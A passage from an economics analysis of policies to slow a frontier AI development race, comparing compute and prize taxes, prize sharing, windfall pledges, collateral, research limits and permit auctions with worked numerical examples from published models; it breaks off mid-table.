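How soon that happens matters a lot in a short race. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If this continues, half of all AI computing power will always be less than nine months old, so the chips that existed when the tax began would soon be a minority. But factories take years to build, and developers have signed long contracts for compute that they would have to pay for anyway. Gan's racing labs need only 18 months to reach AI that outdoes top experts, which may be too short for a tax to change supply much. Announcing the tax early would give suppliers time to scale back their plans, but developers would use that time to stockpile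 chips.

A better reply is to tax only the racers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the top labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so other buyers can take what the labs give up. Suppose there are 120 units of compute in all, and at a price of 1 the racers buy 60 and everyone else buys 60. A 100 percent tax on every buyer would leave this division unchanged. If only the racers pay it, the price before tax falls to 0.75, the racers pay 1.5 and buy 40, and everyone else buys 80. Racing effort falls by a third, with no change in total supply.

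If the tax fell only on research, each company would likewise move chips from research to serving customers, the reverse of what a token tax encourages. The incidence objection is therefore strong against a general tax on chips but much weaker against a tax on research compute. However, a general chip tax is easy to collect, while companies could easily evade a tax on research compute.

### Taxing chips by number or by price

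As chips get more powerful, a fixed charge per chip also falls relative to computing power. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A charge of $1,000 per chip would therefore have fallen from about $485 to $400 per H100 equivalent. The charge would also give developers a reason to buy fewer, more powerful chips.

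A percentage tax rises with the price of chips but not with their computing power. Suppose a chip initially costs 1 and provides one unit of compute, and a few years later a chip costs 2 and provides eight units. If supply is elastic and the prize stays at 90, total effort changes as follows.

| Tax | Total effort at first | Total effort later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 240 |
| 1 per chip | 30 | 160 |
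| 100% of the chip's price | 30 | 120 |
| 1 per unit of computing power | 30 | 48 |

The percentage tax still halves effort in the later period, but the racers use twice as much compute as they did before there was any tax. A charge on each unit of computing power reduces their effort far more. Under the charge in the table, total effort can never exceed 60, however cheap chips become. In the later period, the charge is four times the cost of the compute, so a government that wanted only to halve effort would have to keep lowering the charge.

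Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. A tax on hardware also doesn't cover improvements in software. Gordon and Patel warn that the base of a training tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, but so far developers have spent the savings on more compute. Axios reports that total spending keeps rising even as compute gets cheaper.

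### How large the tax would have to be

The tax base is large. In April, Axios put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and by June Epoch AI had projected $770 billion. A 10 percent tax on the lower figure would raise about $70 billion if nobody changed their plans. But some of this money goes to leases and power contracts, and much of the compute it buys will serve companies that are not in the race.

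The racing labs' spending on research compute is a much smaller base. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the other four leading labs spend in proportion to the compute they had at the end of 2025, the five together will spend about $175 billion. If half of that goes on research, as at OpenAI, a rough estimate of the base for a well-aimed effort tax is just under $90 billion. A broad tax on data centres could raise large sums at a low rate, whereas a tax on racing would need a high rate on a base perhaps an eighth as large.

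The rates under discussion are far too low to slow the race much. In the basic model, a 3 percent effort tax lowers total effort from 60 to 58.3. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so a cut of that size would delay developers by about twelve days. A 100 percent tax would delay them by about nine months, and growth would then continue from the lower level. To keep slowing the race, a government would have to keep raising the rate, and each increase would give developers more reason to move their data centres abroad or to make up the lost time by taking shortcuts on safety.

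## The case for taxing the prize or sharing it

Developers look for ways around an effort tax only because they want the prize. A smaller prize makes every way of racing less worthwhile, so a government that taxes the winner doesn't need to anticipate them all.

Suppose the three developers in the running example spend half their money on compute and half on staff, and can partly replace one with the other. Under one standard assumption about how easily they can do so, a 100 percent tax on compute alone raises the cost of effort by 41 percent and cuts total effort from 60 to about 42. A 50 percent prize tax still cuts total effort from 60 to 30.

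When the racers are the only buyers, scarce chips weaken a prize tax just as they weaken an effort tax. A prize tax works better when other companies also want chips. In the earlier example with 120 units, a 50 percent prize tax cuts the racers' spending from 60 to 30, while everyone else still spends 60. The price falls to 0.75 and the racers get 40 units, the same number as when they alone paid a compute tax. But the prize tax doesn't require anyone to sort chips by who uses them or for what.

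### A tax on the first AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, were early advocates of taxing AI to make such a race safer. They call their model an all-pay contest because the losers pay for their research too. Luck still matters in it, though, so it resembles a Tullock contest with m = 1 more than an all-pay auction. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of building the first AGI is

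ax / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Both teams may fail.

In the main version of the model, each team maximises its chance of winning rather than its profit, as long as it doesn't expect a loss. With a prize of V and a unit cost of c, a team breaks even when aV/(b + x + y) = c, so it keeps investing until the two teams' total reaches aV/c − b. The team with the higher limit invests up to that limit, and the other stays out because it would lose money by joining.

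Suppose the prize is 90, the unit cost is 1 and b is 5. A team with a best chance of 50 percent has a limit of 40, and one with a best chance of 40 percent has a limit of 31. The stronger team invests 40 and the weaker one invests nothing. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will compete for AGI, but they also show how much this depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team cares about profit while the weaker one still cares only about winning, both enter. In the example, the stronger team invests 7.2 and the weaker one invests 23.8.

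A tax at rate t on the winner lowers a team's limit to (1−t)aV/c − b. At 50 percent, the stronger team's investment falls from 40 to 17.5, but its chance of success falls only from 44 to 39 percent. At 89 percent, it drops out. Naudé and Dimitri would set the rate according to the result, with a low rate for a friendly AGI and up to 100 percent for the most unfriendly one, so their tax would partly penalize recklessness.

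Their argument for it conflates two effects. They expect taxation and public procurement to reduce what contestants can win and to raise the amount of research needed to compete. A prize tax reduces the winnings, but it is an effort tax that makes competing more expensive. In their formula, the prize and the unit cost again appear only as a ratio, and a 100 percent effort tax also cuts the stronger team's investment to 17.5. The model supports taxing the race, but it gives no reason to tax the prize instead of the effort.

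Naudé and Dimitri also want governments to offer a second prize for advanced systems that fall short of AGI. If the stronger team can also compete for a second prize of 18, with a best chance of 50 percent, its limit rises from 40 to 49. They see this as an advantage because weaker teams would struggle to keep up and the research would be better, but they admit that it would also make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. The tax enters their algebra as a negative second prize, so a government that wants a slower race would undo part of the tax's effect by offering the second prize.

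Procurement could help more if it replaced the race with a joint project. A government would order the system, write safety constraints into the contract and develop the system with the companies it chose, as European Union rules on "innovation partnerships" already allow. Naudé and Dimitri accept that this would in essence nationalise AGI.

### Why sharing does more than taxing

A second prize paid by the government adds to the total the racers can win. Prize sharing instead takes money from the winner and gives it to the losers, no matter how little they spent.

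Effort depends on the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. If two developers race for a prize of 90 and the winner must give a quarter of it to the loser, the winner keeps 67.5, the loser gets 22.5 and the gap is 45. If the government kept the revenue instead, it would have to tax the prize at 50 percent to narrow the gap as much. A tax on effort would have to be 100 percent to reduce effort by the same amount. Sharing needs only half the rate of the prize tax because each unit transferred narrows the gap by two, lowering the winner's payoff by one and raising the loser's by one.

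With more racers, each loser gets a smaller part. If n racers compete and the losers divide a fraction s of the prize equally, the effect on effort is that of a prize tax at the rate

τ = s·n/(n−1)

With three racers, sharing one third of the prize therefore works like a 50 percent tax. The winner keeps 60 and each loser gets 15, so the gap is 45, the same as under the tax. With ten racers, the winner has to share 45 percent of the prize to match a 50 percent tax, so sharing loses most of its advantage.

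The table compares four policies for three developers, a prize of 90 and m = 1.

| Policy | Total effort | Treasury receives | Expected gain of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% effort tax | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 50% prize tax | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| One third shared among the losers | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Sharing doubles each developer's expected gain, because developers keep the money they save on racing. In the all-pay auction, it halves average total effort to 45 and raises each developer's expected gain from 0 to 15. Equal developers that didn't yet know who would win should therefore all vote for sharing, even though it halves their research. The public would get a slower race but no revenue.

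Paying the losers also attracts developers that don't mind losing. If seven more developers joined the three in the example to claim part of the third of the prize reserved for losers, total effort would rise from 30 to 51. A sharing rule would need to specify in advance who may collect the payment.

### A promise to give the winnings away

The Windfall Clause is a well-known plan for sharing the gains from AI, though not with the losers in particular. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract, before any of them had a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of any such profits to causes that benefit humanity broadly. O'Keefe traces the name to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

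The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of the world's yearly economic output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would give away about a tenth of them.

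These rates would reduce effort only modestly. If the whole prize consisted of such profits, pledging a tenth of them would lower total effort in the running example from 60 to about 54. Even a winner that earned 10 percent of world output would give away only 18 percent, which would lower total effort to 49.

O'Keefe and colleagues give four public reasons for the Clause: to help people who lose their jobs, to spread the wealth, to smooth the transition to advanced AI and to strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. They didn't design the Clause to slow a race. They answer the objection that it would discourage innovation by arguing that windfall profits are too unlikely to make up much of a company's present value, so giving some of them away should change little. They add that a weaker incentive might be acceptable, since the public bears many of the harms of innovation.

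In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues come closer to an argument about racing. They suggest that spreading the money across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe adds that countries would be less likely to take destabilising actions if nearly everyone could count on a gain. A national tax can't reduce competition between countries in this way. If an American company wins 90 and the US treasury takes half, the United States still gains 90 and China gains nothing, so neither government has less reason to want its own companies to win.

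The Clause is cheap to sign because a windfall is unlikely, but this also limits its effect on the race. A company that thinks a windfall very unlikely gives up little by signing, but it probably isn't racing for one. A company that is racing for one has a reason to refuse. Suppose two of the three developers pledge half the prize to causes they don't care about, and the third pledges nothing. In the Tullock contest, the third then invests 21.6 and the others 7.2 each, so it wins 60 percent of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously because investors would also prefer a company that had promised nothing. They suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and give new investors the first claim on windfall profits.

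Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, and they model how the pledge would affect safety. Their model builds on earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, companies differ in ability and choose how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest company wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

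The size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose it is 0.2 ahead of its rival in ability, and each company regards the other's victory as half as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses 40 percent safety, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to 20 percent. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to the rival, but losing to a leader with 40 percent safety is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut its own safety and win.

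Suppose both companies have pledged half of the winnings, and each values a donation at 80 percent of what it would value the money itself. Losing is now less bad relative to winning, because the donation happens whichever company wins. The leader can then raise its safety to 72 percent before the rival has a reason to undercut it. If the companies consider the donations worthless, safety stays at 40 percent, because the pledge halves both the gap between winning and losing and what a company stands to lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel out. In this model, then, a pledge can make the companies more careful only if they care about the cause it funds.

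In Bova and colleagues' main example, pledging the entire windfall removes a 23 percent risk of disaster. Both companies gain if they consider donating the winnings at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The more dangerous the race, the more willing they are to sign, and they usually still prefer having the pledge after learning who is ahead. Bova and colleagues call the effect on safety surprising because O'Keefe and colleagues were aiming at fairness. The result covers a company's willingness to keep its promise during the race, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might refuse to pay.

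The effect on the race also depends on who controls the donations. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the Clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies and concentrate power in their hands. A chief executive who owns 2 percent of a company gets 1.8 from a prize of 90. If the company donates half the prize, the chief executive's shares gain only 0.9. But if they choose the recipients and value control over the donated 45 at a tenth of its amount, winning is worth 5.4 to them, three times as much as before. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign, which would make this problem worse. Letting an independent body choose the recipients, or making a fixed payment to the losers, would avoid it.

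### Deploying before a rival does

Racers also choose when to stop testing and deploy. David Tan models this decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where two racers can each deploy an AGI and the one that moves first becomes the leader. Deploying costs the leader an investment of I. With probability q the system is safe and worth W in total, of which the follower gets a share s and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1−q there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

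Leader: q(1−s)W − (1−q)D − I

Follower: qsW − (1−q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1−q)D, is the same in both lines. It drops out when a racer compares them, which leaves q(1−2s)W − I as the advantage of going first. As the technology improves, W grows, and a racer deploys as soon as this advantage is positive. The deployment threshold is therefore

**W = I/((1−2s)q)**

Suppose the investment is 1, the chance of safety is 90 percent and a catastrophe would cause each racer a loss of 10. If the follower gets nothing, a racer deploys once the system is worth 1.11, even though it would break even only at 2.22. When the system is worth 1.5, for example, the leader expects to lose 0.65 and the follower expects to lose 1. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between 1.11 and 2.22 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss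 from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 3.33 but leaves the deployment threshold at 1.11. In this model, therefore, a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race just by convincing the racers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

A planner who cared about both racers equally would add up their payoffs and count the catastrophe twice. The system would then have to be worth (I + 2(1−q)D)/q, or 3.33 in the example, before anyone deployed it. Setting the racers' threshold equal to the planner's gives the share that the follower must receive:

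**s = (1−q)D / (I + 2(1−q)D)**

With the numbers above, (1−q)D is 1, so the share is 1/(1+2), or one third. If each racer lost 100 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, the share would rise to 48 percent. It always stays below half, because the leader alone pays for the investment and would have no reason to go first if it kept only half of the winnings. A share of one half would hold back even a perfectly safe system. Tan still thinks it wise to set the share too high, since nobody knows D or q and the world can recover from a delay but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

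Tan's planner also ignores everyone outside the race. If a catastrophe caused a further loss of 80 to the rest of the world, the threshold would rise to 12.2 and the follower's share to 45 percent. Benefits to outsiders from a safe system would lower both.

Taxes can produce the same delay at higher rates. In the example, a prize tax of 67 percent or an investment tax of 200 percent also raises the threshold to 3.33. (Tan finds that a liability of 2D on the racer that deploys would do so too.) But under either tax, a racer that deploys at that threshold expects to lose 1, and it deploys anyway because it would lose just as much by following. Giving the follower one third of the winnings also delays deployment until the system is worth its risk to the two racers together, but both then break even.

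### When the catastrophe does not cancel out

The catastrophe disappears from the racers' comparison only if a rival is about to deploy and its system would be exactly as dangerous. If no rival is close, a racer that waits avoids the danger, at least for now. Suppose that a racer expects its rival to deploy with probability r if it waits itself, and that otherwise nothing happens. With no sharing, its threshold becomes

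W = (I + (1−r)(1−q)D)/q

In the example, the threshold is still 1.11 if the rival is certain to deploy. It rises to 1.67 if the rival has a one-half chance of deploying, and to 2.22, where the racer breaks even, if the rival can't deploy at all. A larger catastrophe raises the threshold in the last two cases, so fear of catastrophe does restrain a racer that has time.

Likewise, in Tan's account of a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing it is to strike first. He also accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader weigh the danger properly while its rival was far behind. He expects a sprint once monitoring shows that the rival is close, so he recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, restraint can be stable if the harm from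 a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan says the results differ because their racers are deciding whether to start a race, while his are already near the end of one. His result therefore applies to the last stage of a race and doesn't show that danger fails to slow one with years still to run.

Unequal safety can make the problem better or worse. If a racer thinks its own system is safe with probability q₁ and its rival's with probability q₂, its threshold without sharing is

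W = (I − D(q₁−q₂))/q₁

A racer that puts its own chance of safety at 85 percent and its rival's at 90 percent waits until the system is worth 1.76, while equal racers deploy at 1.11. A racer that puts its own chance at 95 percent deploys at 0.53. Tan considers only the racer that believes it is safer than its rival, and finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both racers can believe this at once, in which case both deploy sooner.

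Sharing the winnings has less effect on such a racer. If one third goes to the follower, the racer that thinks its own system has a 95 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90 percent chance deploys at 1.5, although a planner who accepted its estimate would wait until 2.1. If it thinks the rival's system has only an 80 percent chance of being safe, it will deploy even a worthless system, because the danger it hopes to prevent outweighs the investment. Splitting the winnings equally would not stop it.

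## The case for binding limits or liability instead

An enforced ban on deployment would stop even a racer that thinks its rival's system is much more dangerous than its own, and the government would not need to know what the racer believed. A limit on research has a similar advantage over a tax. To set a tax rate, a government has to predict how developers will respond, which depends on the size of a prize that nobody can measure in advance.

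In the running example, a 100 percent effort tax and a limit of 10 units per developer both cut total effort from 60 to 30. If the prize then turns out to be worth 900 instead of 90, total effort under the tax rises to 300, and the government would need an effort tax of 1,900 percent or a prize tax of 95 percent to bring it back to 30. Under the limit, total effort stays at 30 as long as the developers comply.

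The developers would also be better off if they all complied. With a prize of 90, each developer under the limit spends 10 and wins a third of the time, so it expects to gain 20, compared with 10 under the effort tax and 5 under the prize tax. But if the others keep to 10, a developer that secretly spends 22 expects to gain about 25. The expected fine must exceed that extra 5, so if inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to be more than 50. In an all-pay auction, a developer that exceeds the limit by a tiny amount wins for certain and gains almost 80, which is almost 60 more than it gains by complying, so the fine would have to be about 600. Limits are therefore hardest to enforce in races where a small lead in effort decides the winner.

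### What a month's delay costs a lab

Gan's model shows why labs that share a danger still don't slow down on their own. Each lab divides its compute between research and customers. A lab that puts more into research moves faster through the takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes top experts. Moving faster improves the lab's odds of winning commercial leadership but leaves less time for safety research.

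Suppose one of the three labs finishes a month later than the others. At the model's interest rate of 3 percent a year, the delay reduces the value of its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning also falls, from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. Because the prize is worth three times as much as the business that every surviving lab keeps, this lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

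In return, the lab reduces only the risk of catastrophe from its own system, which is a third of the total. If all three labs waited, the benefit would be three times as large. So the lab agrees to wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least about 8.3 percent of its value, for example from 25 to 27 percent. Gan calls the 8.3 percent figure the lab's hurdle.

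A common rule that delays every lab by a month doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and it reduces the danger from all three systems. The labs as a group therefore gain from another month's delay whenever it improves the chance of survival by more than 0.25 percent. That threshold is one thirty-third of the one each lab applies when racing.

Gan calculates that a month's delay would be worth 8.3 percent at the assumed racing speed. Gan divides this racing hurdle into 0.25 for the later payoff, 0.5 because each lab counts only a third of the benefit, and the remaining 7.5 for the contest. If labs would race that fast in such danger, something strong must be driving them, but the calculation doesn't show that they would.

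### A common rule and one lab's restraint

A government could weaken either of the two causes that make racing labs behave differently than they would under a common rule. A tax that took the whole commercial prize would end the contest. Holding each lab liable for the losses its own danger caused the other labs would make that lab count the full benefit of waiting. Gan models neither policy but removes the two causes one at a time, which indicates the most each policy could achieve.

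The table covers two scenarios, one with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and one with 25 percent. Some of the figures, including the 48 months in the last row, follow from Gan's formulas and percentages.

| | Length of takeoff (75% scenario) | Risk (75% scenario) | Length of takeoff (25% scenario) | Risk (25% scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 25% |
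| No contest for the prize | 55 months | 12% | 33 months | 10% |
| Each lab counts the other labs' losses | 37 months | 33% | 37 months | 8% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% | 48 months | 4% |

Ending the contest reduces risk far more than liability does in the more dangerous scenario and slightly less in the other. The common rule has the lowest risk in both, but only by a small margin in the less dangerous one. A racing lab's hurdle there is 1.7 percent, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule, so the labs' own choices are closer to what they would choose together than in the more dangerous scenario.

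The best common rule in the 75 percent scenario is close to a ban, allowing labs to put only 0.06 percent of their compute into research. They still finish within six years because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which gives each lab nearly 2,900 times as much by the end. It is unclear who would pay for that growth once research had almost stopped. A milder rule may be closer to what a government could impose. If the rule can delay the labs by no more than a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is 47 percent.

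Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule binding all three. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. The rivals slow down a little because each now wins about half the time, so another month's lead adds slightly less to its expected payoff. If the lab cuts its research to 5 percent instead, the risk is 65 percent, whereas a rule holding all three to 5 percent would lower it to 40 percent. A voluntary agreement at the slower pace would not last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

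Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the labs as much as the best common rule. Every lab would have to publish its research findings immediately, which is the most complete form of prize sharing. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take the whole danger into account because its findings would advance every lab's systems. But any delay in publishing would restore part of the lead, labs could keep some research secret, and foreign rivals would get the findings too.

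All these results depend on safety research making progress while the labs wait. Without that progress, a longer takeoff would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which makes the common rule look better than it is, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the labs, which makes the rule look worse.

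### When firms would stop by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two competing firms would advance if each could stop for good at any time. A firm keeps its profits after stopping, unless a disaster ends both firms' profits. It therefore keeps advancing as long as doing so raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of losing them all. An advance that permanently raises profits by 5 percent is worth a 4 percent risk of disaster but not a 6 percent risk.

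In one of the paper's examples, with time counted in years, the hazard of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and keeps growing. Advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30 percent a year because the technology becomes more valuable, and at another 50 percent because the firm takes business from an equally advanced rival. In equilibrium, both firms continue for three and a half years, until the hazard reaches 80 percent a year. The chance of disaster by then is 78 percent. If better technology didn't take business from the rival, the firms would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

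A flat tax on profits would not make these firms stop any earlier, because it reduces what they gain by advancing and what they could lose in the same proportion. A tax on development would make them stop only slightly earlier. Even if it took a firm's entire profit for as long as the firm kept developing, both firms would continue for 3.1 years at a discount rate of 10 percent, because the tax would end when they stopped but the higher profits would continue. A legal limit on how far the technology may advance could stop them at any point the government chose.

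The firms stop at 80 percent only if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. Each then knows that if it stops, its rival will too. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In another example, with a constant hazard of 100 percent a year, endless racing is possible only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If detection is fast, firms go past the stopping point only briefly.

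Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm can't be sure whether its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes two years in the same example and each firm sees less than a 9 percent chance that the other would stop, both race forever. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly when the danger is smaller. By the same formulas, it would be 38 percent if the hazard were 60 percent a year.

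Speeding up detection can at first make cooperation harder, because a firm can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. Suppose the hazard is again 100 percent a year and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other would stop. If detecting a stop takes three years, they can still agree to stop together. If it takes one year, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a willing rival would soon follow. Inspections that are only somewhat faster may therefore not help.

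*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and firms face a hazard only when they exceed it. "Pacing" means staying at that level. Suppose a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by about 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety research raises the safe level half as fast as firms can raise capability. If the hazard from racing is constant and below 5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, both may race or both may pace. Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the rival's lead is not.

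A government could therefore achieve much with a light rule in the middle range, where each firm only needs to be confident that the other will comply. In the low range, it would have to hold firms to a limit against their own interests. That may well be necessary, because a hazard of 4 percent a year is low only to a firm that counts nothing but its own profits. Faster safety research would help in either case. If it advanced nine tenths as fast as the firms could, the two boundaries would fall to 1 and 2 percent.

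Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival sees any of it. In the middle range, pacing may last only if firms reveal new systems soon after developing them.

### Collateral and fees

Under liability, a government charges for danger instead of effort or winnings. An ordinary lawsuit would come too late, because nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan therefore proposes that a racer hand over collateral before it deploys an AGI. An independent custodian would return the collateral once the system had proved safe. A racer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit its collateral, even if no catastrophe followed.

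Only the racer that deploys can lose the collateral, so it doesn't cancel out of the comparison between leading and following as the shared catastrophe does. With collateral of K and no sharing of the winnings, the value at which a racer deploys becomes

**W = (I + (1−q)K)/q**

where I is the cost of deploying and q is the chance that the system is safe. In the earlier example, where I is 1, q is 90 percent and a catastrophe costs each racer D = 10, collateral of 10 raises this value from 1.11 to 2.22. Collateral of 20 raises it to the planner's threshold of 3.33. The required sum is always 2D, or twice what the catastrophe would cost each racer. If the catastrophe also cost the rest of the world 80, the sum would be 100.

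Tan admits that nobody could post this much collateral, since the cost of global ruin would exceed the wealth of any company or government. He thinks the rule fits smaller disasters better, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He adds that a smaller sum still delays deployment, and that a racer can't be sure which kind of disaster its system might cause. But he concedes that a racer close to total dominance might be willing to lose its collateral.

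The required collateral may be smaller than Tan calculates. His formula assumes that the racer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under his proposal an uncertified racer forfeits it either way. If the loss is certain, collateral of 2 is enough in the example, instead of 20. A racer could then keep the collateral by getting a certificate, so the collateral would mainly enforce a safety standard. It would work only as well as the certifiers do, and Tan accepts that liability needs safety checks that outsiders can audit.

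Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a fee that no government has to impose. A voluntary intermediary would arrange deals in which labs share compute, data or designs, and would charge for each deal based on the expected damage from the extra speed it brought. The fees would fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Labs would pay because arranging such deals themselves would cost more. Kapelko expects their gains to exceed the fee comfortably, but the fee rises with the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose waiting a year improves the chance of safety by 5 percentage points and the value of AGI grows by 10 percent a year. The fee then exceeds the labs' gain whenever a catastrophe would cost each lab more than the combined value of their two projects, so the most dangerous races would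 have no deals and raise no revenue. Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme also fails if the research it funds speeds up capabilities too much.

### What companies have offered

AI companies have made commitments on safety but not on speed. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the pace of research.

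Gan expects audits to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race. For example, if audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would then raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, bringing the risk back up to 66 percent. Making the Accord's commitments legally binding would not change this, since each lab could still choose its own speed.

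OpenAI has since proposed limiting capability itself. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*).

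A capability limit reduces the prize as well as the danger. Developers could still race to reach it, but the leader would have to wait while the others caught up, so it could not build a decisive lead. The race would start again each time the limit rose, unless all the labs had caught up by then. Inspectors could test a finished model without knowing how much compute went into it, but they would have to know that the model existed. Until a government enforces such a limit, each lab has the same reason to break it as Gan's labs do to break a pledge on speed.

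### The reply from supporters of taxes

The need for monitoring, which is the usual objection to limits, is a good reason to prefer a prize tax, which doesn't require measuring research, but a poor reason to prefer an effort tax. A limit on research compute and a tax on it require the same records, and developers gain more by evading the tax. In the running example, a developer that secretly evades a 100 percent effort tax while its rivals keep their effort at 10 raises its expected gain from 10 to about 25. Secretly breaking the equivalent limit raises it from 20 to about 25.

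Agreement is a more serious difficulty. Companies that agree among themselves to do less research double their expected gain in the example from 10 to 20, the kind of result competition law exists to prevent. Gan notes that American authorities judge research ventures and technical standards case by case, and would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A tax needs no agreement between companies and leaves them with less of the gain. A legal limit needs no agreement either, but neither policy binds companies in other countries. If two of Gan's three labs were abroad, a national limit would have no more effect than one lab holding back alone.

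In the example, the effort tax also raises 30 and the prize tax 45, while the limit raises nothing. Taxes let each company decide how much research is worth its cost, whereas a fixed limit restricts useful research as firmly as wasteful racing. If the prize grew from 90 to 900 because AI had become much safer and more useful, a limit of 10 units per developer would block research that a tax would allow. Whether a firm limit is an advantage therefore depends on why the prize has grown.

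A government could get both the firm limit and the revenue by auctioning permits for research compute. If it sold permits for 30 units in the running example, their price would settle at 1 and the sale would raise 30, the same as under the 100 percent effort tax. If the prize then rose to 900, total effort would stay at 30, the price of a permit would rise to 19 and the revenue to 570. These figures assume that developers buy permits only to use them. In a winner-take-all race, a rich developer might also buy permits to keep them from its rivals, so the government would have to cap how many any one company could hold.

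## Whether a decisive advantage can be taxed

Permits and effort taxes make racing more expensive whatever a developer hopes to win, but the effect of a prize tax depends on what the prize is. A tax office can take a share of a company's profits, but not of its influence over governments, its safety from rivals or the prestige of having been first.

Let M be the money part of the prize, which a tax collector can reach, and A the advantage part, which no collector can. The whole prize, V, is M + A. A prize tax leaves the winner with (1−τ)M + A, so it multiplies effort by

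**((1−τ)M + A) / (M + A)**

An effort tax still multiplies effort by 1/(1+t). The table gives total effort in the running example, where it is 60 without a tax.

| Money part | Advantage part | 50% prize tax | 100% prize tax | 100% effort tax |
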